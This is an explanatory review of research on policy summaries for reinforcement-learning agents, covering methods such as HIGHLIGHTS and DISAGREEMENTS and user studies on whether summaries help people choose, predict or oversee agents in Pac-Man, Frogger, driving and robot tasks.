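# Do policy summaries help people predict what an AI agent will do and where it will fail?

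## What is a policy summary, and how is it tested on people?

A policy summary is a short account of how a trained software agent behaves across the situations it can meet. It may consist of video clips, still images, a diagram or text, and it should let a person judge the agent without watching everything it does. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of the founding studies date from 2017 to 2023 and used small games, grid worlds and driving simulators. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and listed 13 that summarize a policy through sequences of behavior and eight that do so through single decisive states. Researchers propose methods more often than they test them on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation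 of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

Even a simple maze game has far more positions than anyone could look at, and a highway has even more. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pointed out that most recorded footage is dull (a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour) and that viewers may give up before anything informative happens. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, imagine a passenger who hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without an accident. The figure is reassuring, but she still doesn't know which situations the car can't handle. A summary therefore has to represent the agent's behavior with a few examples, and the choice of examples matters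 a great deal. Amir and Amir compare the task to making a scouting video of an athlete, except that a scouting video shows the athlete at their best, while a summary of an agent should include its failures.

### The terms, in one game

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation, called a state, and chooses an action. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. A state consists of the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, plus the pellets still on the board. The actions are the moves open to Pac-Man, at most four. The reward is the number the game returns after a move. In the version Amir and Amir used, an ordinary pellet is worth 10 points, a power pellet 50, and a ghost 200. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only for a short period after eating a power pellet.

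A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state. Some policies always give the same action in the same state, while others assign each action a probability, and the agent draws one according to those probabilities. A summary has to convey the policy to people, who see only the actions it produces.

Most of what follows relies on Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s,a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a power pellet worth 50 points that Pac-Man reaches on its third move adds 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 to the Q-value of the first move, and any ghosts it then catches add more. Q-values are learned estimates, so a badly trained agent has inaccurate ones, which will affect its summary too.

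### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir introduced, builds a video summary from the states where the choice of action makes the largest difference. It measures the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a),

the gap between the best and the worst action by the agent's own reckoning. When a driver can take this turn or the next one and arrive at the same time, the gap is close to zero. At a highway exit it is large, because a miss costs a long detour.

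The algorithm works while the agent plays:

1. The agent plays a simulated game with its finished policy, and the algorithm keeps the latest 40 states, with the actions taken in them, in a rolling memory.
2. At each new state the algorithm computes I(s).
3. While the summary holds fewer than five clips, any state qualifies. Once it is full, a new state has to exceed the least important one in the summary, and then takes its place.
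4. Ten states after a state has qualified, the algorithm saves the contents of the memory as its clip. The clip thus runs from 29 states before the important moment to ten states after it.
5. For 50 states after a state has qualified, no other state can enter, which prevents overlapping clips.

After 50 games, five clips of 40 states remain. The neighboring states provide context, since a single frame of a car or Pac-Man rarely makes sense alone. The spacing rule has a small drawback. If a more important state turns up 20 moves after one that has qualified, it gets no clip of its own, and the existing clip ends too early to include it.

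Important states also tend to resemble one another, and five clips of Pac-Man slipping past a ghost in the same corner are hardly more informative than one. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant from the same paper, therefore changes the comparison in step 3. It finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one (by the distance between their feature values, for example) and replaces it only if the new state is more important. Less important scenes of a different kind can then stay in the summary.

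### Critical states

Huang and colleagues start from the same intuition but use a different criterion. They call a state critical when a few actions are far better than the rest, and they give two ways to find such states.

Under one definition, which uses only the policy, a state is critical if the entropy of the policy's choice there falls below a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A policy that picks each of four moves 25% of the time has an entropy of 2 bits, while a policy that picks one move 97% of the time and each other move 1% of the time has about 0.24 bits. Under the other definition, a state is critical if the difference between its highest and mean Q-values, max Q(s,a) − mean Q(s,a), exceeds a threshold. That difference is roughly what the agent would lose by moving at random instead of choosing its best action.

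The entropy rule doesn't work well for a policy that is nearly certain everywhere, because every state then looks critical. Ordinary training can produce such a policy. Huang and colleagues avoided this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which encourages the policy to act randomly wherever doing so reduces reward only slightly. They still found the Q-value rule more reliable in practice, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy. To make a summary in their driving experiment, they ran each policy for 10,000 time steps, took the most critical tenth of the states, sorted these into ten clusters of similar states and showed the most critical state from each cluster. The clustering serves the same purpose as the diversity rule in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

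The following example uses invented Q-values to compare the rules. In state A, Pac-Man stands at an open crossing with the ghosts far away. In state B, a ghost is one step to his left and a power pellet is to his right.

| | Left | Right | Up | Down | Max − min | Max − mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 295 | 310 | 300 | 305 | 15 | 7.5 |
| State B | 40 | 420 | 240 | 260 | 380 | 180 |

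Suppose the summary holds five clips with importance values of 90, 120, 150, 200 and 260. State A stays out of the summary, while state B enters it and, under HIGHLIGHTS, replaces the clip with value 90. If the clip with value 260 shows almost the same scene as B, with a ghost close by and a power pellet within reach, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces that clip instead and keeps the one with value 90. With a threshold of 50, B is also a critical state, but A is not.

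The rules give different results when only one action is bad. A state with Q-values of 40, 420, 415 and 410 has an importance of 380, the same as state B, although three of its four actions are almost equally good. The difference between maximum and mean drops to about 99. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter measure for its Pac-Man agents, the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is 160 in state B and only 5 here. Amir and Amir conceded that the worst action is a poor basis for comparison when an agent has many actions and would never consider the worst.

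A deeper weakness of all these rules is that they rely on the judgment of the agent being examined. If an agent hasn't learned that an approaching ghost matters, its Q-values in that state will be nearly equal, the state's importance will be close to zero, and the clip will never appear in the summary. Amir and Amir recognized this risk for weak agents. Huang and colleagues try to make use of it, since a viewer who notices that a car's critical states don't include a red light has learned something about the car. But the viewer has to notice what is missing from a set of ten pictures, and Huang and colleagues consider the mental burden on the viewer the main drawback of their approach.

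Summaries also come in other forms. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) choose the examples from which a computer model of the viewer can best reconstruct the policy. An abstract policy graph groups similar states into nodes and shows how the agent usually moves between them. Other summaries use ordinary sentences to describe such groups of states, or what the agent usually does in them.

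### What the participants have to do

Experimenters test whether a summary works by studying people who use it, and they have set those people quite different tasks. A good result on one task does not by itself show that the summary helps with another.

The simplest task is choosing between agents. Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, both made with the same method, and picked the agent they would like to play on their behalf, with a bonus of ten cents per correct pick. The clips did not show the score. The answers are easy to mark because the researchers know which agent scores higher, and the task resembles a decision that buyers face. But researchers can learn little from a correct pick about how the person made it. Some participants favored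 an agent because more of its maze was empty, and a viewer can tell a strong player from a weak one without being able to predict what either will do at the next junction. The percentage of correct picks also depends on how much the two agents differ, so the result for one pair is a poor guide to the result for another.

Asking people to predict an agent's next action comes closer to measuring whether they understand it. After a practice round, Lage and colleagues showed participants nine states that the summary had left out and asked what the agent would do in each. They chose states in which the agent's actions were evenly represented, so that no one could score well by always naming the most common action. The task tests whether people can generalize from a few examples, as a summary is meant to help them do. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation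 in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list its limits. People can sometimes guess the answer from common sense, the task is awkward when actions are continuous or very numerous, and predicting one move correctly shows little understanding of an agent that needs hundreds of moves to reach its goal.

Strategy recognition tests whether people can identify an agent's overall goal. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants had to match an explanation to one of the four. The method needs several agents with clearly different goals, and recognizing a goal on a list is easier than naming it unprompted. The correct answer can also be hard to determine. Septon and colleagues found that the size of a reward did not determine what a Pac-Man agent preferred.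 The maze holds so many ordinary pellets that an agent with unweighted rewards concentrated on them, even though they were the least valuable items. The team watched the agents' actions and Q-values over several full games before deciding which answers were correct.

The most important decision for anyone supervising a machine is when to take over. Huang and colleagues showed participants individual situations from Pong (a two-player table-tennis video game) or highway driving and asked whether they would take control. Taking over is right when the action matters and people have reason to doubt the policy from the summary, either because it showed a wrong action in a similar state or because it showed nothing similar. The raw rate of intervention is nearly useless as a measure, since a person who always takes over never misses a failure. A better measure is whether people intervene more where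 the policy is weak than where it is sound. The test was also limited because participants answered a question about a picture and did not actually take control.

In fault-finding tasks, people name a defect or predict a failure. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched ten runs of an agent that started in one room of a small grid world, then guessed whether it would reach its goal from a different room. This task bears most directly on safety because it concerns situations outside the agent's training. But with only two possible answers, people can score well without understanding the agent. If it fails in 65% of the test cases, someone who always answers "fail" scores 65%. Naming the defect is harder, and researchers can mark the answers only if they already know the agent's defects.

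Studies also collect ratings, in which participants state on a five- or seven-point scale how much they trust the agent, how confident they are in an answer, or which of two summaries they find more helpful. Gyevnar and Towers defend ratings as a complement to scored tests, because people may not adopt a tool they dislike and because comparing ratings with actual scores exposes overconfidence. Ratings are weak evidence that a summary works, however. Amir and Amir found confidence an unreliable guide to correctness, as did Towers and colleagues. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think it sufficient because they do not know what it left out. Trust ratings are also harder to interpret because more trust is not always better. Huang and colleagues, for example, looked for higher trust in the better policy and lower trust in the worse one. Some studies also record how long people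 take to answer, which is easy to measure but, as Gyevnar and Towers note, very noisy.

### What a summary has to beat

A score of 53% means little without a baseline, and studies use very different baselines.

The lowest baseline is chance, the score expected from random guessing (50% for a choice between two agents, 25% for a choice among four goals). But anyone who knows Pac-Man expects it to run from ghosts, and will predict some moves correctly without having seen the agent. Researchers can measure the effect of this prior knowledge by testing a group that gets no summary, and Gyevnar and Towers recommend such a "No Explanation" condition for every study. Another option is to give the group a performance statistic, which is slightly more informative and similar to what users usually get today. In the Pong study by Huang and colleagues, one group learned only that the policy wins in 95%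 of cases.

Other conditions show the agent's behavior without carefully selecting it. Amir and Amir made one kind of summary from the first clips of the agent's run, which is what a viewer would see by watching from the start until time ran out. Huang and colleagues used one minute of continuous driving in a similar role. The most informative comparison is with random summaries, which sample moments uniformly from the agent's runs, so they mostly show common situations. Septon and colleagues use a different name, but the frequent states they show to their comparison group serve the same purpose. In the Pac-Man experiments, the random and HIGHLIGHTS summaries both had five clips of 40 states, so they differed only in how the clips were selected.

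This is why a summary can beat chance easily but barely beat a random summary. Imagine a test with four possible answers in which people score 25% by guessing, 35% from general knowledge, 50% after a random summary and 53% after one chosen by an algorithm. Of the 28 points between the last score and chance, 10 come from what people already knew, 15 from seeing any footage of the agent and only three from the selection algorithm. A paper that reports only the 53% and the 25% shows that people can learn from examples, but not whether the algorithm helped.

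Many studies compare one designed method with another. This can show which is better, but both may still be no better than random clips. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants answered questions about a team of agents using charts in one trial and short animations in the other. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a new kind of diagram with abstract policy graphs, one for each agent, side by side. Lage and colleagues tested two selection methods on people and compared the scores with chance levels of 25% and 20%, but they included random summaries only in their computer simulations. Their human data can therefore show that one method beat the other, but not whether either is worth computing instead of picking clips at random.

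### Who sees what, and how to read an odds ratio

In a within-subject design, every participant sees every kind of summary. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, each of the 40 participants made nine choices, one for each combination of three pairs of agents and three summary methods. Because an experienced gamer brings that experience to every condition, differences between people largely cancel out and the study needs fewer participants. The drawback is carry-over, since a participant may still remember a revealing clip of an agent when the same agent appears in a less revealing one. Amir and Amir randomized the order, which spreads this effect across the conditions but cannot remove it.

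A between-subject design gives each participant only one kind of summary. Lage and colleagues divided 147 people into four groups of 35 to 39, one for each combination of selection method and domain. Seeing one kind of summary can't affect how a participant responds to another, but one group may happen to contain more able people, so the study needs larger groups to even that out. Studies often combine between-subject and within-subject comparisons. In the driving study by Huang and colleagues, 60 participants each saw one kind of material, but all of them judged both the better policy and the worse one.

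Amir and Amir report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p / (1 − p). If 60% of people answer correctly, the odds of a correct answer are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, or three right answers for every two wrong ones. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means the odds are the same in both.

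In their first experiment, the odds ratio for HIGHLIGHTS against random clips was 2.38. If 60% of people choose correctly with random clips, the odds of a correct choice are 1.5. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 3.57 with HIGHLIGHTS, which is a probability of 3.57 / 4.57, or about 78%. People in this example are about 1.3 times as likely to be right with HIGHLIGHTS, not 2.38 times, which would give an impossible 143%. Confusing the two ratios is also common in other fields. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a subsidy for malaria tests with an odds ratio of 2.7, where people with the subsidy were only 1.45 times as likely to take a test.

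Amir and Amir follow the convention that odds ratios from 1.5 to 3 are small effects, those from 3 to 5 medium and those above 5 large. But the change in percentage points also depends on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 2.38, which counts as small, raises a group from 50% to 70%, but it raises a group at 90% to only a little under 96%.

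## Do summaries help people choose the better agent?

Amir and Amir ran their selection task twice with three Pac-Man agents, first with 40 crowd workers and then with 48. Both times, people picked the higher-scoring agent more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips. The size of the benefit varied a lot with the pair of agents and with the footage HIGHLIGHTS was compared with.

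### Two experiments with three Pac-Man agents

Participants read a tutorial on the rules, passed a quiz, and earned $1.50 plus the bonus for correct picks. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In the close pair, the 400-game agent's average score is 21% higher than the 200-game agent's. The 2,000-game agent's average is 40% higher than the 400-game agent's in the middle pair and 69% higher than the 200-game agent's in the wide pair.

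Experiment 1 compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with the first clips of a run. Experiment 2 dropped the first clips and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio for a correct choice | Where the difference was significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 1 | 12.09 | All three pairs |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 1 | 2.38 | Middle pair only |
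| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2 | 3.06 | All three pairs |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 2 | 5.15 | All pairs taken together |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | 2 | 4.2 (close pair) | Close pair only |

If 60% of people chose the better agent after watching random clips, an odds ratio of 3.06 would mean that 82% chose correctly after watching summaries, and an odds ratio of 5.15 would mean that 89% did.

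Amir and Amir have a sensible explanation for why only one pair was significant in Experiment 1. The two weakest agents play so similarly that no summary makes the choice easy, while the strongest and the weakest differ so much that random clips are enough. On this explanation, a selection algorithm helps only when the difference between the agents is moderate. But in Experiment 2 HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on every pair, and it did so again when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments. They point out that each participant could get a different random summary, so the baseline varied between experiments. The benefit over random clips seems real, but 88 people are too few to say for which pairs it is largest.

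HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's advantage on the close pair is encouraging for the diversity rule, but it may depend on one or two clips. Its summary of the weakest agent included a clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man, and its summary of the middle agent showed Pac-Man eating ghosts. Participants often mentioned these scenes when they explained their choice. If another run of the algorithm had picked five clips without a death, it might have done no better than plain HIGHLIGHTS. People who saw the plain HIGHLIGHTS summaries of this pair also did worse than in Experiment 1, which widened the gap, but the gap stayed significant when Amir and Amir added the earlier data.

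### Why the first moments misled people

The odds ratio of 12.09 is by far the largest in the two experiments, in large part because people did so badly with the first clips. Those clips were most misleading for the wide pair, which should have been the easiest to judge. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers saw the best agent take more risks early in the game and rated it lower as a result. One participant expected the agent's "risky turns" to end its game before its rival's, but it scores 69% more than that rival.

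The best agent's risks probably made sense given what came later, because it could escape ghosts and reach the power pellets that let it eat them. Its HIGHLIGHTS summary and some of the random summaries showed this skill, but the first clips did not. Someone who watches only the first clips sees Pac-Man let the ghosts come close but doesn't see what it gains by doing so.

Random clips improved the odds over first clips by a factor of roughly 5, as estimated by dividing 12.09 by 2.38. So most of the gain over watching from the start came from sampling the whole run, which doesn't require an importance formula.

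### Confidence and preference

Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7. In Experiment 1, they were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with first clips on the middle pair (odds ratio 7.44) and the wide pair (3.64), and they were also right more often on both pairs. The results against random clips were mixed. People were more confident after random clips in one comparison and after HIGHLIGHTS in another, both with odds ratios a little above 2, but Amir and Amir use the same name for both comparisons, so it is unclear which pair each result belongs to. On the middle pair, confidence did not differ between HIGHLIGHTS and random clips, even though this was the only pair in that experiment on which HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did.

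In Experiment 2, people's confidence again did not match their accuracy. Compared with random clips, HIGHLIGHTS tripled the odds of a correct choice but did not detectably change confidence. Compared with plain HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised confidence on both the close pair and the wide pair, but people chose better only on the close pair.

Amir and Amir showed people two summaries of the same agent and asked which was more helpful for assessing it. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 fully favors HIGHLIGHTS, the median was 6 against first clips and 5 against random clips. The preference was statistically clear only for the best agent, with medians of 7 and 6. In Experiment 2, people again preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips only for the best agent, and they had no clear preference between HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

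Amir and Amir give two possible reasons. The first is that a strong agent has more skills to display, so the choice of clips matters more than it does for a weak agent, which looks much the same in any five clips. The second is that the weak agents' inaccurate Q-values may cause the algorithm to select the wrong moments. This would be more worrying for anyone who wants to use summaries to identify bad agents.

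### Summaries built for comparison

HIGHLIGHTS makes each agent's summary separately. Two competent agents may regard the same states as important and act alike in them, in which case their summaries look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. Amir and Amir had already suggested in 2018 that people comparing two agents might do better with states in which the agents' actions differ. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, turned the suggestion into an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which works as follows:

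1. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. In every state the algorithm also asks the other agent, the Disagreer, what it would do.
2. When the two actions differ, the algorithm records a disagreement state. It lets the Disagreer play on alone for a few steps (five in the game Frogger, ten on a simulated highway), saves what happens, and returns to the point where the agents parted.
3. The Leader continues from there until the next disagreement. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the Leader's choices determine which situations come up.
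4. The algorithm ranks the disagreements by how far apart in value the two agents end up, and keeps the top five for the summary. It rejects clips that start or end in the same state or that overlap too much.

The ranking in step 4 needs a common scale, because two agents' Q-values can differ in size for reasons that have nothing to do with the game. Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and define an agent's value for a state as its highest rescaled Q-value there. They then add the two agents' values to get V(s). If s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach after the same number of steps, the importance of the disagreement is

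|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|.

Suppose the Leader's frog ends on a log near the goal, which the Leader values at 0.8 and the Disagreer at 0.7, for a sum of 1.5. The Disagreer's frog ends on a bank that the two agents value at 0.3 and 0.4, for a sum of 0.7. The importance is the difference between the sums, 0.8, so the clip will probably be included in the summary. If the two agents' cars pass a truck on different sides but end up in the same place, the importance is zero and the clip is left out.

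The formula can also assign zero importance to a strong disagreement. If each agent values its own end state at 0.8 and the other's at 0.3, both sums are 1.1 and the importance is again zero. The formula thus favors cases in which both agents value the same end state more highly. This is useful for finding the stronger agent but may hide conflicts between agents with different preferences. An earlier version of the paper, *I Don't Think So* (2021), also describes a measure that would catch such conflicts, based on how much more highly each agent values its own action than the other agent's. The drawback of that measure is that the agents may reach the same state a few steps after a disagreement that appeared serious. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) reuses the definition of a disagreement state to contrast what two agents prefer.

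### Frogger and the highway

In Frogger, the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. Amitai and Amir trained an expert agent that scored 110,000 on average, one that perceived oncoming cars poorly and scored 55,000, and a mid-range agent that scored 50,000. They showed 74 crowd workers summaries made by either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS and asked them to pick the better agent in each of the three pairs, again for ten cents per correct answer.

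The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on every pair. Its success rate was 49 percentage points higher for each pair that included the expert and 24 points higher for the pair of weaker agents. The 2021 version of the paper reports these gaps as rank-biserial correlations, which equal the difference in success rates when answers are either right or wrong.

A gap of 49 points also means that at most 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group could have recognized the expert, whose score is twice that of either rival. Amitai and Amir trace this to one clip in which the expert's frog leaps back and forth between logs, which made it look indecisive. As with the opening moments in Pac-Man, the very large effect occurred where the other summary had misled people. For the third pair, the researchers ranked the two weaker agents by their average scores over ten games, but averages of 55,000 and 50,000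 over so few games are weak evidence that one agent is better.

DISAGREEMENTS picks different moments than HIGHLIGHTS does, and it shows both agents on the same screen, starting from the same situation. The experiment didn't test these two differences separately, so perhaps any side-by-side footage would have helped. The study had no group that saw randomly chosen side-by-side clips and no group without a summary. Amitai and Amir cite work by Huber and colleagues with Atari agents for the claim that HIGHLIGHTS beats random clips.

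In their second experiment, three cars with different rewards drove on a simulated highway, and none was better or worse than the others. One was rewarded for speed and a clear lane ahead, another for distance from the nearest vehicles, and the third for speed and keeping to the right-hand lane. Each of the 45 participants saw both kinds of summary and judged which of two cars showed a given trait more strongly.

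Here DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on one pair of cars (p = 0.014), mostly because of a single question. The HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping car happened to contain only clips of it in the right-hand lane, so the car looked like the one rewarded for being there. On one question about the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Its clips showed the clear-lane car driving faster than its rival in an empty lane, and people concluded that it gave less priority to keeping its distance. Amitai and Amir consider their method at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. A safer conclusion from 45 people and two pairs of cars is that DISAGREEMENTS showed no sign of being worse overall.

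Most participants found the two methods equally beneficial. Among the rest, more people found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch. The groups' confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly in either experiment, even though one group in Frogger chose far better than the other.

### Robots that can move in any direction

DISAGREEMENTS works only for agents that choose from a short list of actions. A robot that sets its speed and direction freely will almost never choose exactly what another robot would, so nearly every state counts as a disagreement. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of distance. At each step, they treat the two robots' actions as lists of numbers and sum the squared differences.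 At the end of the run, they do the same with the robots' final states. They need this final comparison because two robots that swerve in opposite directions and then swerve back have acted very differently but end up in the same place.

The method also uses a search program to find suitable situations. The program controls the simulated surroundings but not the robots, puts both robots through identical conditions, and learns which sequences of events make them diverge most. Du and colleagues used three versions of one robot from different stages of its training, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. The robots had to cross a space with ten simulated pedestrians.

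Forty crowd workers judged videos that showed two robots heading for the same goal. Workers picked the better robot in 114 of 120 answers (95%) with videos from the search, but in only 65 of 120 (54%) with videos in which the surroundings varied at random, which is hardly better than guessing. In a harder task, they ranked all three robots correctly in 65% of cases with the searched videos and 30% with the others, where guessing would succeed one time in six. Du and colleagues report no significance test, but the gap in the two-robot task is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Because both conditions showed two robots together, the difference comes from which situations people saw, which the Frogger experiment could not establish.

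The participants' impressions also fit the idea that ordinary footage stops being useful as agents improve. After the random videos, 80% agreed that the robots they had ranked worst and middle were easy to tell apart, but only 35% agreed for the middle and best. After the searched videos, the figures were about 70% and 80%. These are again impressions rather than scores, and many people who found the random videos easy to judge ranked the robots in the wrong order.

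### From the better agent to one that is good enough

None of these experiments let people reject both agents. Someone who picks the 400-game Pac-Man agent over the 200-game agent earns the bonus, but the 400-game agent still plays poorly. A buyer or supervisor more often has to decide whether a particular agent is good enough for a task, which is harder than choosing between two agents because of how summaries work.

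Most methods deliberately pick unusual moments, which can mislead a viewer who is judging a single agent. Five clips of narrow escapes do not show how often ghosts catch Pac-Man, and Amir and Amir want future summaries to convey how likely each situation is. The distortion partly cancels when people compare two agents, since both appear in their tensest moments and the viewer only has to see which copes better. The problem for judging one agent is worse with contrastive summaries. If two cars both ignore red lights, they do not disagree about red lights, so DISAGREEMENTS will never show the viewer that fault. Huang and colleagues come closer to testing judgments of a single agent in their driving study, where they asked about trust in each of two policies.

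Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) partly tested this question in *Assessing Policy Updates*. They had 280 people correct an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava in a small grid world. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a new policy from a set of trained ones, which could be better or worse than the old one. For one group, the system adopted every update and only notified participants of the change. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. Depending on their group, they saw the policies on the board where they had just corrected the agent, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

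People who saw the board with the largest difference were more often right about which policy was better on average across 18 boards than those who saw the same board again (p = 0.003) or a random one (p < 0.0001). The advantage was greatest for harmful updates, which they judged correctly in 72.7% of cases. People who saw the same board again were right in only 42.0% of these cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people assuming that feedback always helps, though some of those updates may also have improved the policy on the one board these people saw.

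Two features of the study make these results look stronger than they are. The tests seem to have treated every round as a separate observation, although each person contributed several, and this would make the p-values too small. More importantly, the researchers used the true scores to find the board with the largest difference, but anyone who has those scores can just tell the user which policy is better. DISAGREEMENTS relies only on the agents' own estimates.

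After the last round, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. This choice is close to judging whether the agent is good enough to use, and the benefit here was much weaker. People who had seen the most different boards handed over to the agent more often than those who had seen random boards (p = 0.02). They did not hand over significantly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the notice-only group (p = 0.078), even though all three tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach. The benefit may have been weaker partly because each person made only one such choice.

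A more encouraging result was that, among people who had seen the most different boards, those who handed play over to the agent had better agents than those who did not. No other group showed this pattern. But the analysis cannot show who decided correctly, because it did not compare each agent with the person who could have played instead. Satisfaction was again a poor guide to how well the demonstrations worked. The three groups that saw demonstrations rated them about equally, and people who had seen the same board rated them highest for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

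*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, late 2026) gave a similar choice to 16 people who use coding agents (language-model programs that write and edit software on request) for their own work. Each participant supplied a recorded session, and a simulated version of that person then worked through part of the same task with three agents, for up to three turns each. Participants predicted how the agents would rank, read the replays without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again. The replays were partial demonstrations on a familiar task rather than summaries of a whole policy.

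Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking and ten changed their first choice. These numbers are close to the roughly 13 changed rankings and 11 changed first choices expected if people ranked three hidden agents at random. The replays may have corrected false beliefs, or the participants may have been unable to tell the agents apart. The study did not check the new rankings against any measure of which agent had done the work best.

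Twelve participants concluded that a smaller and cheaper model was enough for their session. On average they moved Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol down. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark of 58 other tasks, however, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.6 against 78.0 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 77.2 against 71.7 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The participants may still have been right about their own sessions, but three turns are a short trial for deciding that.

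## Do summaries help people predict an agent's next action?

The main experiments on prediction gave every participant some examples or another explanation of the agent, so we cannot tell from them how much a summary helps compared with none. Most compared ways of choosing the examples. Methods meant to choose better examples raised accuracy in some tasks, made no difference in others and sometimes made easy predictions less accurate. Only one research team compared its method with random examples. The first version of the method did not clearly beat them, and a revised version beat them narrowly.

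### Choosing examples for a particular kind of viewer

HIGHLIGHTS picks moments when a lot depends on the agent's choice, but those moments may reveal little about what the agent does the rest of the time. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) instead built a computer model of the viewer and selected the examples from which this model would learn the most about the agent. This approach is called machine teaching.

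Lage and colleagues put the task in a formula. Choose a summary T of k state-action pairs (a state together with what the agent did in it) so as to maximize

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*).

Here M is the model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy that M reconstructs from the summary, and π* is the agent's true policy. The function ρ measures how well the two policies agree, for example by the share of states outside the summary in which they choose the same action. A summary that is excellent for one M can be nearly useless for another, so the method depends on assuming correctly how people generalize.

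Lage and colleagues compared two such assumptions. The first is that viewers use imitation learning (IL), copying what the agent did in similar states without inferring a goal. The second is that they use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), working out which rewards would explain the examples and then planning the actions that would earn the most reward.

Suppose an agent moves across a board of colored tiles, and the summary shows it stepping right from a green tile onto a blue one, where it stops. Viewers must then predict its move from another green tile, which has a blue tile to its left. If the IL viewer compares only the color under the agent, it predicts a step to the right. The IRL viewer concludes that the agent's goal is to reach blue tiles and predicts a step to the left. The IRL viewer is probably correct here, but it needs to understand how actions lead to outcomes. Someone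 reading an unfamiliar medical chart may not know what a treatment does, and copying the decision from a similar chart may then be the best available method.

To make a summary for the IL viewer, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It links all the states to one another and gives more similar states stronger links. Known actions spread along these links to states whose actions the viewer has not seen.
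2. It tries out each state-action pair that is not yet in the summary and counts how many of the remaining states the viewer would then predict wrongly. It can do this because it has access to the agent's true actions.
3. It adds the pair that leaves the fewest errors and repeats the search until the summary holds k pairs.

For the IRL viewer, the algorithm uses the fact that every action rules out some possible rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colors of the tiles the agent visits, and w is the list of weights. If the agent chose action a in state s when it could have chosen a′, then

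w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,a′)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s,a) lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect after taking action a, with later amounts counting for less. The inequality means that a must earn at least as much reward as a′. An algorithm called SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching) gathers all the inequalities that the full policy implies and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly adds the trajectory, or run of consecutive states and actions, that accounts for the most remaining inequalities. When a few trajectories account for all of them, Lage and colleagues fill the rest of the summary with random ones.

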